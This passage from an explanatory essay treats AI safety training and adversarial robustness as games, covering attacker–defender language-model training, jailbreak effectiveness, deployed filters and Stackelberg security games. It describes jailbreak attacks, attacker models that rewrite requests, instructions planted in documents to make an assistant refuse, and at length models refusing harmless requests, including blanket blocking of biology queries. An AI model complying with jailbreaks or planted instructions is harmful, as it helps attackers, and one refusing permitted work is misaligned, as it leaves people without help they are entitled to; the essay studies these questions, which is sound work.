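The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model, because a model that refuses every question can be an equilibrium of the simplified game. Suppose no reply to some harmful request earns more than 0. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing alone. The proof also treats each reply as fixed. If replies vary, the theorem limits only their average reward, and a model that earned 1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time would average 0.8 despite its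 unsafe replies. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

To discourage blanket refusal, they start half of the games from harmless requests and add a second reward. The defender gains this reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The next table sets both rewards to 1 and assumes that the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal.

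| Request | Reply | Reward for avoiding harm | Reward for refusing correctly | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the last column, so the attacker gains more from a harmful answer than from gibberish, even though the game is zero-sum. The weakness is in the defender's reward, which is as high for answering a harmless question with gibberish as for answering it helpfully.

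In the experiments, training also lowered the defender's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, won 36.9% of these comparisons before training and 21.0% after it. When Liu and colleagues trained the defender on a fixed set of requests, with no active attacker, it won 22.5%, so the attacker's goal can't explain most of the drop. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised the figure to 38.1%.

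### An attacker with its own reward

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, gives the attacker its own preferences instead of the reverse of the defender's. They argue that using the reverse makes the attacker's task too easy, since it could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

| Request | The defender wants | The attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

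Deflection means steering the conversation toward safe, related information. Under its instructions for harmful requests, the judge scores a good deflection 8 to 10, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and an unreadable or irrelevant reply 0 to 2. Unreadable or irrelevant replies are therefore bad for both sides, which is the main difference from a zero-sum game. When a reply is readable and on topic, the two sides still want roughly opposite things.

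The attacker could also cheat by changing the question. Suppose the original request asks how to forge a prescription, and the attacker rewrites it to ask what a prescription normally contains. The defender will happily comply, but a forger would learn little from the answer. A faithfulness check rejects rewrites like this one. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a harmful or harmless request.
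2. The judge checks whether each version keeps the original meaning. A faithful version always beats an unfaithful one, and if both are unfaithful the program skips the request.
3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version. It doesn't see the original request or its class.
4. The judge picks the better reply to each version by the defender's standard.
5. The judge compares the two winning replies by the attacker's standard, which decides which version of the request wins.
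6. The program makes each model more likely to produce its winning text and less likely to produce its losing text.

For the last step, write π for the defender's current probability of giving a reply and π₀ for its probability before training. The loss for a winning reply y₁ and a losing reply y₂ is

loss = log( 1 + e^(−βz) ), where z = log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) )

Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, z is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the winning reply becomes ten times as likely and the losing reply becomes a tenth as likely, z is about 4.6 and the loss falls to about 0.49. The attacker's loss has the same form, with versions of the request in place of replies.

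### Safety and usefulness after training

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, and compared the trained models with the originals and with Self-RedTeam. All figures below are percentages. The first four rows show how often the models gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests. The next two show how often they answered harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a Linux process.

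| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Harmful answers: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmful answers: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
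| Harmless requests answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless requests answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Quality of answers: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

Models trained with AdvGame gave fewer harmful answers than models trained with Self-RedTeam in seven of eight comparisons, and AdvGame better preserved the quality of ordinary answers. But it also raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests in WildJailbreak from about 1% to about 30%.

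These tests use fixed sets of attacks, but Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to each model. Under two attacks that produce readable text, Qwen gave harmful answers 7.2% and 10.0% of the time after training with AdvGame, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% after Self-RedTeam. A third attack produces unreadable strings of characters, which AdvGame's attacker never does in training. AdvGame had no advantage under this attack, with a rate of 25.3% compared with 23.4% for Self-RedTeam.

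The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues used a Qwen model supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers, but they trained the Llama version themselves. Their Llama model answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for theirs, or 85.2% without the added ordinary conversations. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams scored the answers.

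### How much the attacker's reward contributed

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than the attacker's reward. It uses separate models for the two roles, has the judge compare replies instead of scoring them one at a time, and generates text with a moving average of recent versions of each model. Paulus and colleagues report no experiment that changes only the attacker's reward between the zero-sum version and their own, but several of their experiments help narrow down the reward's effect. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

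| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with a training algorithm like Self-RedTeam's | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The second row is closest to the missing experiment, but it changes the attacker's reward and separates the two models at the same time. Together, the two changes produced between 16% and 58% of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam on the three tests.

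The attacker in the fourth row learned only to write in the right format, so the reward for fooling the defender had no effect. The defender still kept 75% to 97% of its advantage over Self-RedTeam. Giving the attacker its own reward therefore added only a little compared with using an attacker that learned nothing about winning. That reward could still be much better than a zero-sum one if a zero-sum attacker would have learned to cause gibberish and made the training counterproductive, but Paulus and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

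Without the moving average, AdvGame gave more harmful answers than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, even though its attacker still had its own reward. As in image classification, the details of training can matter more than the attacker's goal. A direct test of the goal's effect would change only the attacker's preferences in AdvGame, making them the reverse of the defender's, and count how many of the attacker's wins came from unreadable replies.

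### Training on internal activations

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the attacker's aim. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) let an attacker alter the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between reading a request and producing a reply. The attacker changes them directly at several layers, within a fixed limit, so it doesn't need to find wording that would have the same effect. The model then learns to refuse despite the change.

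In these experiments, the untargeted and targeted attackers both pushed the model away from refusing. The only difference was that the targeted attacker also pushed it toward a particular harmful answer.

Compared with targeted training, untargeted training gave Llama3-8B similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, and much worse protection against two. Targeted training reduced the success rates of those two attacks from 48.8% and 19.7% to 6.8% and 0.9%. But untargeted training did less damage to the model's general performance. Targeted training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

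A worst-case guarantee also covers harmful answers: if a model refuses with a probability of at least 99% under every allowed change, the probability of a harmful answer is at most 1%. Real training rarely gets that far, so it matters which changes the model is trained on. Suppose one change leaves a 1% chance of refusal and a 99% chance of gibberish, while another leaves a 40% chance of refusal and a 60% chance of a harmful answer. The logarithmic loss on the refusal is about 4.6 for the first change and 0.9 for the second. An untargeted attacker picks the first because its loss is higher, so the model is never trained against the second, which is the change that would help a criminal.

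### What a harmful answer is worth to the attacker

An attempt to get around a model's refusals, known as a jailbreak, may produce a useless answer. In extreme cases the answer is gibberish, but more commonly it sounds right and is wrong. It is hard to measure how often plausible answers are wrong, because few people are qualified to check instructions for making a weapon, and those who are shouldn't publish their corrections.

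Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. For example, they instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics, which it then did more than 99% of the time, and used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

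Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others that were just as good at preventing refusals barely reduced it. Jailbreaks that heavily rewrote the request tended to reduce accuracy the most. Since the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, the refusal training had hidden the model's abilities without removing them.

A defender who counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack may therefore overestimate what attackers gain. The same is true in image classification, where many errors are of no use to the attacker. However, the overestimate is shrinking for language models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice questions that were mostly about biology. The average loss in performance was 33.1%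 for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest, when it could reason at length. The strongest automated attack tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

The defender may still have some protection on harder tasks. Across all the models, the tax was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task that required a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers of the most capable models not to count on jailbreaks making answers much worse.

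### Who attacks harmless requests?

Both training games also reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, but it is hard to say who would want this outcome. Users have no reason to make a model refuse their own questions. Someone who gets a needless refusal will usually try to clear up the misunderstanding, for instance by adding that the process they want to kill is on a Linux computer. Like the honest senders in the spam game, these users change their inputs in ways that help the defender.

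A third party could have a motive to attack. Language models now read web pages, documents and the output of other programs, and someone who controls such a text can plant instructions in it. For example, a company might hide a passage in its terms of service that makes an assistant refuse to summarize them. Paulus and colleagues mention both denial of service and planted instructions, but their attacker rewrites the whole request, which only the user could do.

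The harmless half of the game is better understood as a training device. Liu and colleagues explain that if the attacker rewrote only harmful requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Rewritten harmless requests also stand in for honest questions that look suspicious, such as those from novelists, nurses or security engineers, which a model still has to answer.

Practice on disguised harmless requests doesn't clearly reduce needless refusals. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with training on fixed requests, half of them harmless, with no attacker to rewrite them. In all five models they tried, the version trained with Self-RedTeam answered fewer disguised harmless requests, by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points, and fewer disguised harmful ones, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. Training against an active attacker made the models more cautious overall, and the practice on harmless requests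 didn't fully make up for it.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the large increase in Llama's refusals to a weak attacker. They think Llama's attacker couldn't generate enough difficult harmless requests for the defender to learn from, whereas Qwen's could. If they are right, a stronger attacker would reduce needless refusals, even though no real user has that attacker's goal.

### The price of caution

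Needless refusals by a language model correspond to the clean accuracy that image classifiers lose in worst-case training. The next table compares these refusals with the protection gained, using disguised requests from WildJailbreak. "Safeguards removed" is a version of Llama that someone had altered to rarely refuse. The last column is calculated by dividing the fall in harmful answers by the rise in needless refusals.

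| Model and training | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Self-RedTeam | 0.8% → 3.4% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 0.8% → 2.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 0.8% → 3.1% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 16 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 1.6% → 6.4% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 10 |
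| Llama3.1-8B, safeguards removed, Self-RedTeam | 0.8% → 19.4% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 0.0% → 5.6% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 11 |
| Llama3.1-8B, AdvGame | 1.2% → 30.1% | 58.6% → 6.4% | 1.8 |

Suppose a developer considers one harmful answer as bad as one needless refusal. Self-RedTeam improves Qwen2.5-7B unless suspicious-looking harmless requests outnumber disguised harmful ones by more than about 29 to 1. For Llama with AdvGame, the limit is 1.8 to 1. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, both limits are 100 times as high. The Self-RedTeam figures come from Liu and colleagues and the AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues. The two groups used different judges, so small differences between the methods mean little.

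How often the trained models refuse harmless requests also depends heavily on the test. On XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words but are not disguised, Self-RedTeam made four of the five models refuse less often. Results for training on internal activations vary even more. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama3-8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones. Paulus and colleagues found that the published model answered 62.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest. When Liu and colleagues applied the method, their Llama3.1-8B answered 0.4% of a similar set and their Qwen2.5-7B answered 55.2%. They found the method sensitive to technical choices such as which layers to alter, so poor settings may explain some of these refusals.

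Some needless refusals provide no protection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the examples used in safety training. A harmful request also contains harmless phrases, and a model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to refuse whenever those phrases appear. For instance, if many harmful examples began with "give me step-by-step instructions," a model might refuse to give step-by-step instructions for baking bread.

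In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's refusals of harmless queries by an average of 10.35% without retraining it. They compared the model's word choices with and without an instruction to be extremely cautious, and used the difference to adjust its tendency to refuse. Refusals of malicious queries rose by 0.13%, so in this case refusing the harmless queries had not helped the model refuse malicious ones.

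Letting a model reason before it replies can also help. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from Self-RedTeam, the share of disguised harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 85.2% to 52.8%. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, point out that such reasoning may only justify a decision the model has already made. They therefore put both sides of the game inside one model's reasoning. One part explores how to produce an unsafe answer, which helps show whether the request is really harmful, and the other makes sure the final answer is safe.

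### Filters on deployed models

Companies also add separate filters that read the conversation and block suspicious exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's systems. Its filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's chatbot, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), first checks the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, and then uses a classifier that takes more. It was the most robust and the most efficient of the four systems compared.

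Even a 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate can mean many extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get dangerous help, and the filter stops nine in ten of these attempts. In a million conversations, it prevents nine harmful answers and adds 3,800 refusals, or about 420 per harmful answer prevented. Preventing an answer that might help someone make a biological weapon justifies that many refusals, but preventing a merely rude answer does not.

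Anthropic made a much more cautious choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This reasoning depends on how bad an error could be for the defender, and it holds even if most people who ask about biology are not attackers. The company made mistaken blocks less disruptive by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered.

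An average can hide how much more the filters affect some users, such as biologists, than others, such as novelists. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, saw the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. It also reports that another tester, Vals AI, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

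The kinds of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged have also changed as the filters have changed. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By September 2026, however, Anthropic listed biology among the categories where its filters produced the fewest false positives.

Needless refusals seem to be much rarer outside the areas these filters cover. Anthropic found very low rates of them for Fable 5 in tests involving its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic reports that a later model, Opus 5, has one of the lowest rates of any recent model and consistently gives harmless replies to single harmful requests.

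Some of a filter's false positives come from letting attackers see it. Anthropic at first used hidden filters on requests about developing advanced language models, and didn't tell users when a filter had acted. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. A visible filter puts the defender in the Stackelberg game, where attackers can adjust their requests until one gets through. Anthropic still made these filters visible, calling the hidden ones "the wrong tradeoff," because users should know what safeguards are in place and why.

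## What happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's goal

Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a network against attackers who wanted distant errors, such as a cat labeled "truck", and it beat worst-case training by 6 points against those attackers. But when an attacker wanted any error at all, it was right 33.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% after worst-case training. A wrong guess about the attacker's goal would therefore have lost about twice as many points as the right guess gained. In an appendix, they concede that worst-case training is "safer" for changes of a given size, because it covers every goal.

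The risk of being wrong about the attacker's goal is the main reason to train for the worst case despite the argument against it. This risk affects all four premises of that argument, especially the fourth, that the defender knows enough about attackers' goals to do better.

### When the defender doesn't know the goal

In *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Barford and Zhu worked out what a defender should do without knowing the attacker's goal. Their defender makes predictions with a fixed, public formula, as an insurer might when estimating an applicant's future costs. An attacker alters the inputs to pull the prediction toward a target. The defender knows which alterations are possible, but not the target, how the attacker measures distance from it, or how much the attacker minds the effort.

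If the defender can't rule out any attacker, this general-sum game reduces to a zero-sum one. Some alteration moves the prediction furthest from what it would have been. One possible attacker wants exactly the resulting prediction and doesn't mind the effort, so that attacker would make this alteration, and no other attacker could do more damage. The defender should therefore prepare for what Alfeld and colleagues call a "phantom" attacker, who wants the largest error.

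One experiment tested worst-case defense on price forecasts for ten futures markets. The defender could verify one of the last five days' prices, which stopped the attacker from falsifying it. Verifying the most useful day reduced the loss from the worst attack by between 78% (the Russian ruble) and more than 97% (silver). These figures are only for the worst attack, so they don't show how well the defense would work against a trader who wants the forecast to reach a particular price. But preparing for the worst attack has little downside here, because verifying a price doesn't make the forecast less accurate when nobody attacks, whereas worst-case training does make an image classifier less accurate in that case.

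Most defenders know more about the attacker's goal than this one does. An email provider, for example, knows that spammers want their mail delivered, and defenders can learn more from past attacks. Ehrenberg and colleagues tried to identify attackers' targets from attacks on existing CIFAR-10 networks. The wrong answers of undefended networks revealed every target, but with worst-case training they revealed only 54.2% of the targets of attackers with one target per class. Comparing each alteration with simulated attacks on every possible target identified all of them, but this method requires the original picture as well as the altered one and assumes that attackers always pursue their real targets.

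The attacker's goal can also change after the defender has learned it. The defender can retrain, but only after noticing the change, and by then some of the new attacks have probably succeeded.

### Many attackers with narrow goals

The first premise, that real attackers don't maximize the defender's loss, may hold for each attacker but not for the group. If one vandal wants stop signs read as "yield", another wants them read as a speed limit, and others want them read as each of the remaining signs, then every possible error is one that some vandal wants.

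Attackers with a single target per class are, as a group, less harmful than a loss-maximizing attacker. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, the worst-case-trained network did about 24 points better when each picture's attacker was chosen at random from all those in this group than it did against the loss-maximizing attacker. This is because most of them want an error that they can't cause on the picture they are given.

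The difference shrinks if attackers can choose their pictures. Suppose a small change can make one particular sign read as "yield" but as nothing else. The vandal who wants "yield" may find that sign, while vandals with other goals look for other signs. With enough attackers and enough searching, every vulnerable picture is found by someone who wants the error it is vulnerable to. The worst-case assumption then accurately describes the group, although no single attacker fits it.

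### Training on a wrong guess

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested what happens when the defender guesses the attacker's goal wrong, and whether hedging helps. To hedge, they trained each batch on the assumed goal with probability 1 − ε and on a random other goal with probability ε. Each attacker had one target per class. Some attackers were chosen at random. The tests also included the easiest and hardest attackers for a worst-case-trained network, which was right 77.3% of the time against the easiest and 59.8% against the hardest.

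When the defender guessed the attacker's goal correctly, strategic training beat worst-case training, even with ε at 0.8 and against the hardest attacker. The test of a wrong guess used whichever other attacker did each network the most damage. Raising ε reduced the damage, but even at ε = 1, when the assumed goal had no special weight, the network remained less accurate than a worst-case-trained one, because training on random goals prepares a network for the average attacker rather than the worst one.

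Most of the harm from a wrong guess disappeared when the attacker's real goal was of the same broad kind as the guessed one. When the defender had prepared for the hardest attacker but met another who also wanted errors between similar classes, the wrong guess did no noticeable harm. When the defender had prepared for the easiest attacker but met another who also wanted errors between dissimilar classes, strategic training trailed worst-case training at small ε, caught up quickly as ε rose, and was slightly ahead at an ε of about 0.7. Knowing what kind of error attackers want may therefore be enough, without knowing their exact targets.

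A more serious danger is that attackers will study the defense and target whatever it leaves unprotected. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG, the older of their image networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attacker wants | Worst-case training | Trained for nearby errors | Trained for distant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.7 | 72.2 | 80.3 |
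| Nearby errors | 46.4 | 50.9 | 23.8 |
| Distant errors | 56.8 | 48.5 | 69.8 |
| Any error | 39.9 | 33.7 | 25.0 |

When the attacker switched to nearby errors, the accuracy of the network trained for distant ones fell from 69.8% to 23.8%. That is 22.6 points below the network given worst-case training, but still far above the 0.1% accuracy of a network with no defense. The last column also shows that the attacks are imperfect. An attacker who wants any error should lower accuracy at least as much as one who wants only nearby errors, but accuracy was slightly higher against the attacker who wanted any error.

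The defender can also hedge by substituting a worst-case attack when an attack on the assumed targets fails during training. This works better than random goals in one respect. In a test with two targets per class, it reduced the loss against an attacker who wanted any error from 17.5 points to 4.7. It also reduced the advantage over worst-case training from 2.3 points to 1.3 when the defender's guess was right.

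### When a Stackelberg solution promises too much

The second premise is that the worst-case value understates what the defender can get. The Stackelberg value can overstate it, because the standard calculation assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender can usually ensure this with a tiny change of strategy, but *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a change may not exist if guards have to follow fixed routes.

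In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Target 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

The standard solution divides the guard's time equally between the two routes. The attacker then expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from the fourth. The solution assumes the attacker will choose target 2, which would give the defender 50, but the defender cannot make this happen. If the guard spends slightly more time on the first route, the attacker prefers target 1. If the guard spends slightly less, the attacker prefers target 3. Either way, the defender gets about 0.

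The next table compares this division with two others. The payoffs are calculated from the example.

| Strategy | Guard's time on the first route | Promised payoff | Payoff the defender can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | 1/2 | 50 | About 0 |
| Best that Guo and colleagues' method can guarantee | Just over 9/14 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Worst-case | 31/35 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The worst-case strategy is much too cautious here, but it still guarantees more than the standard Stackelberg strategy does. A defender who plays the Stackelberg strategy could therefore get less than the worst-case strategy guarantees, even when they know the attacker's payoffs exactly.

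Guo and colleagues also generated random games in ten larger settings, with 400 to 800 targets. In 18% to 38% of the games, the standard solution's predicted payoff for the defender was higher than the payoff it could guarantee, and in 4% to 14%, another strategy had a better guarantee. If guards can skip any target on their route, the problem goes away for every target they cover at least some of the time, because the defender can guard that target slightly less without changing anything else.

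Ties also hurt the defender when attackers make mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who chooses each target with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is what the attacker expects to gain there. An attacker with a high λ rarely makes mistakes, but at any λ, targets with equal U are equally likely to be chosen. In the game above, an attacker who chose evenly among the first three targets would leave the defender with about 16.7 instead of 50.

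Rahman and colleagues applied this model to decoys in two computer networks with real vulnerabilities. In 144 scenarios where the defender misjudged the attacker, planning for mistakes gave the defender 46% to 175% more utility than the standard Stackelberg strategy. They report that the defender gives up very little for this protection. The defender only has to assume that an attacker with several equally good options may not choose the one that is best for the defender, rather than that the attacker is trying to maximize the defender's losses.

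### What pessimism costs, and when it is worth it

The third premise is that preparing for the worst reduces accuracy or protection. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) looked for such a loss in a simulated ransomware attack. Their attackers all wanted to control more than 80% of a 50-machine network, but they differed in what they knew. The "optimistic" attacker saw only the machines it controlled and their neighbors, while the "pessimistic" attacker saw everything the defender saw.

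Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender against each attacker for 3,000 episodes and then tested both defenders for 500. The defender trained on the optimistic assumption did better on average. The other defender used precautions with smaller penalties less often and relied more on restoring machines to their original state, the action with the largest penalty. Restoring made up 41.9% of its actions, compared with 33.4% for the optimistic defender.

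This is good evidence that overestimating an attacker can make a defender overreact, but it isn't evidence about goals. The training procedure also caused some of the defender's poor performance. The pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses and stopped looking for ways to win. It got worse when Galinkin and colleagues trained it for longer. A strategy that really maximized the worst-case result wouldn't have that problem against the attacker it was designed for.

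Training against a loss-maximizing opponent can also teach the defender nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a game in which the players' interests partly coincide. One player, trained only to lower the other's reward, learns to choose an action that makes every reply equally bad, so the other player can't learn anything. A language-model attacker that always caused gibberish output would be an equally poor training partner.

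Worst-case training can still be the better choice if successful attacks are disastrous. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained two ResNet18 networks, one for distant errors and one for the worst case. Suppose that attackers alter 100 of every 10,000 pictures and turn out to want any error. The worst-case network then makes about 12 fewer errors on the altered pictures but about 525 more on the unaltered ones. It is therefore the better choice only if an error on an altered picture does more than about 43 times as much harm as one on an unaltered picture. That is implausible for a photo-sorting service, but it could easily be true for a self-driving car, because its ordinary mistakes may be harmless while those induced by attackers may not be.

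The same reasoning applies to whether to use a defense at all. A network with no defense makes about 1,300 fewer errors on the unaltered pictures than the worst-case-trained one and about 45 more on the altered ones, so the defense breaks even when an error on an altered picture matters about 29 times as much as an error on an unaltered one. Anyone who defends a classifier against rare attacks has already decided that those attacks matter much more than ordinary mistakes.

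### How sure the defender has to be

Let q be the probability that the defender's guess about the goal is right. Compared with worst-case training, relying on the guess gains G if it is right and loses H if it is wrong. Relying on it pays on average when

q × G > (1 − q) × H, which is the same as q > H / (G + H)

In Korzhyk and colleagues' game with three targets, relying on the guess means dividing the guard's time almost equally. Compared with the worst-case division, this gains 5/11 if the guess is right and loses 7/33 against a loss-maximizing attacker, so the condition is

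q > (7/33) / (15/33 + 7/33) = 7/22

The defender should rely on the guess if it is more than about 32% likely to be right. The true threshold may be lower, because even if the guess is wrong, the attacker may not be trying to maximize the defender's loss. For instance, the equal division would give the defender 2/3 against an attacker who always attacked target 2, which is more than the worst-case division would give.

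The rule is more demanding for image classifiers. The next table is based on Ehrenberg and colleagues' results for networks trained for distant errors, and on the assumption that if the defender's guess is wrong, the attacker wants to cause any error. The road-sign ResNet18 results come from runs with equal batch sizes.

| Pictures and network | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Probability needed |
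|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 6.0 points | 12.1 points | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 13.0 | 14.3 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 12.9 | 20.2 | 61% |
| Road signs, ResNet18 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Road signs, VGG | 8.0 | 7.1 | 47% |
| Road signs, ViT | 9.4 | 13.1 | 58% |

These thresholds count only altered pictures, and they would be lower if they included the better accuracy on unaltered ones. They would be higher against an attacker who targeted the errors the defender had neglected, rising from 52% to 63% for VGG on CIFAR-10. On road signs, two of the networks trained on the guess that attackers wanted nearby errors did slightly better than worst-case-trained ones even when the attacker would accept any error, so for them the guess carried no measured risk.

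### Giving up a little of the guarantee

A defender doesn't have to choose between trusting a guess completely and ignoring it. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, combine a prediction of the opponent's behavior with a guaranteed minimum. Their method chooses the strategy x that maximizes

w × (payoff if the prediction is right) + (1 − w) × (payoff if the opponent best-responds to x)

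while making sure that no action by the opponent can push the average payoff below v − r. Here w is the defender's confidence in the prediction, v is the worst-case value, and r is a safety margin. If r is 0, the defender has to play a worst-case strategy. A larger r leaves more room to act on the prediction.

Damer and Gini's main example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which the defender expects the opponent to play Rock. A cautious mixture of moves earns 0.7 whether the opponent plays Rock or best-responds. A bolder strategy earns 1.5 against Rock but −0.5 against a best response, so switching to it gains 0.8 in the first case and loses 1.2 in the second. The method switches when w reaches 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2. They prove that the weighted gain and loss are equal at every such switch, in any game. This is the decision rule above, except that a wrong prediction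 here means the opponent is self-interested, and the margin r deals with a malicious opponent.

A small margin can help the defender a lot. The next table shows the three-target game with a margin added, but leaves out the tiny shift that makes the real attacker choose target 3.

| Guaranteed payoff | Margin r | Guard's time at targets 1, 2, 3 | Against the real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/11, or about 0.55 | 0 | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.55 |
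| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 0.21 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |

Giving up less than 0.05 of the guarantee raises the defender's payoff against the real attacker by 0.2. Further reductions in the guarantee bring smaller gains. A defender who thinks the guess is between 18% and 40% likely to be right should choose the second row. If that probability is 7/22, the first and last rows are equally good on average, and the second row is better than both.

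If the opponent has a move that hurts the defender equally whatever the defender does, every strategy has the same worst case, so the margin rules out none of them. Damer and Gini don't use it in such games.

### Attackers who pretend

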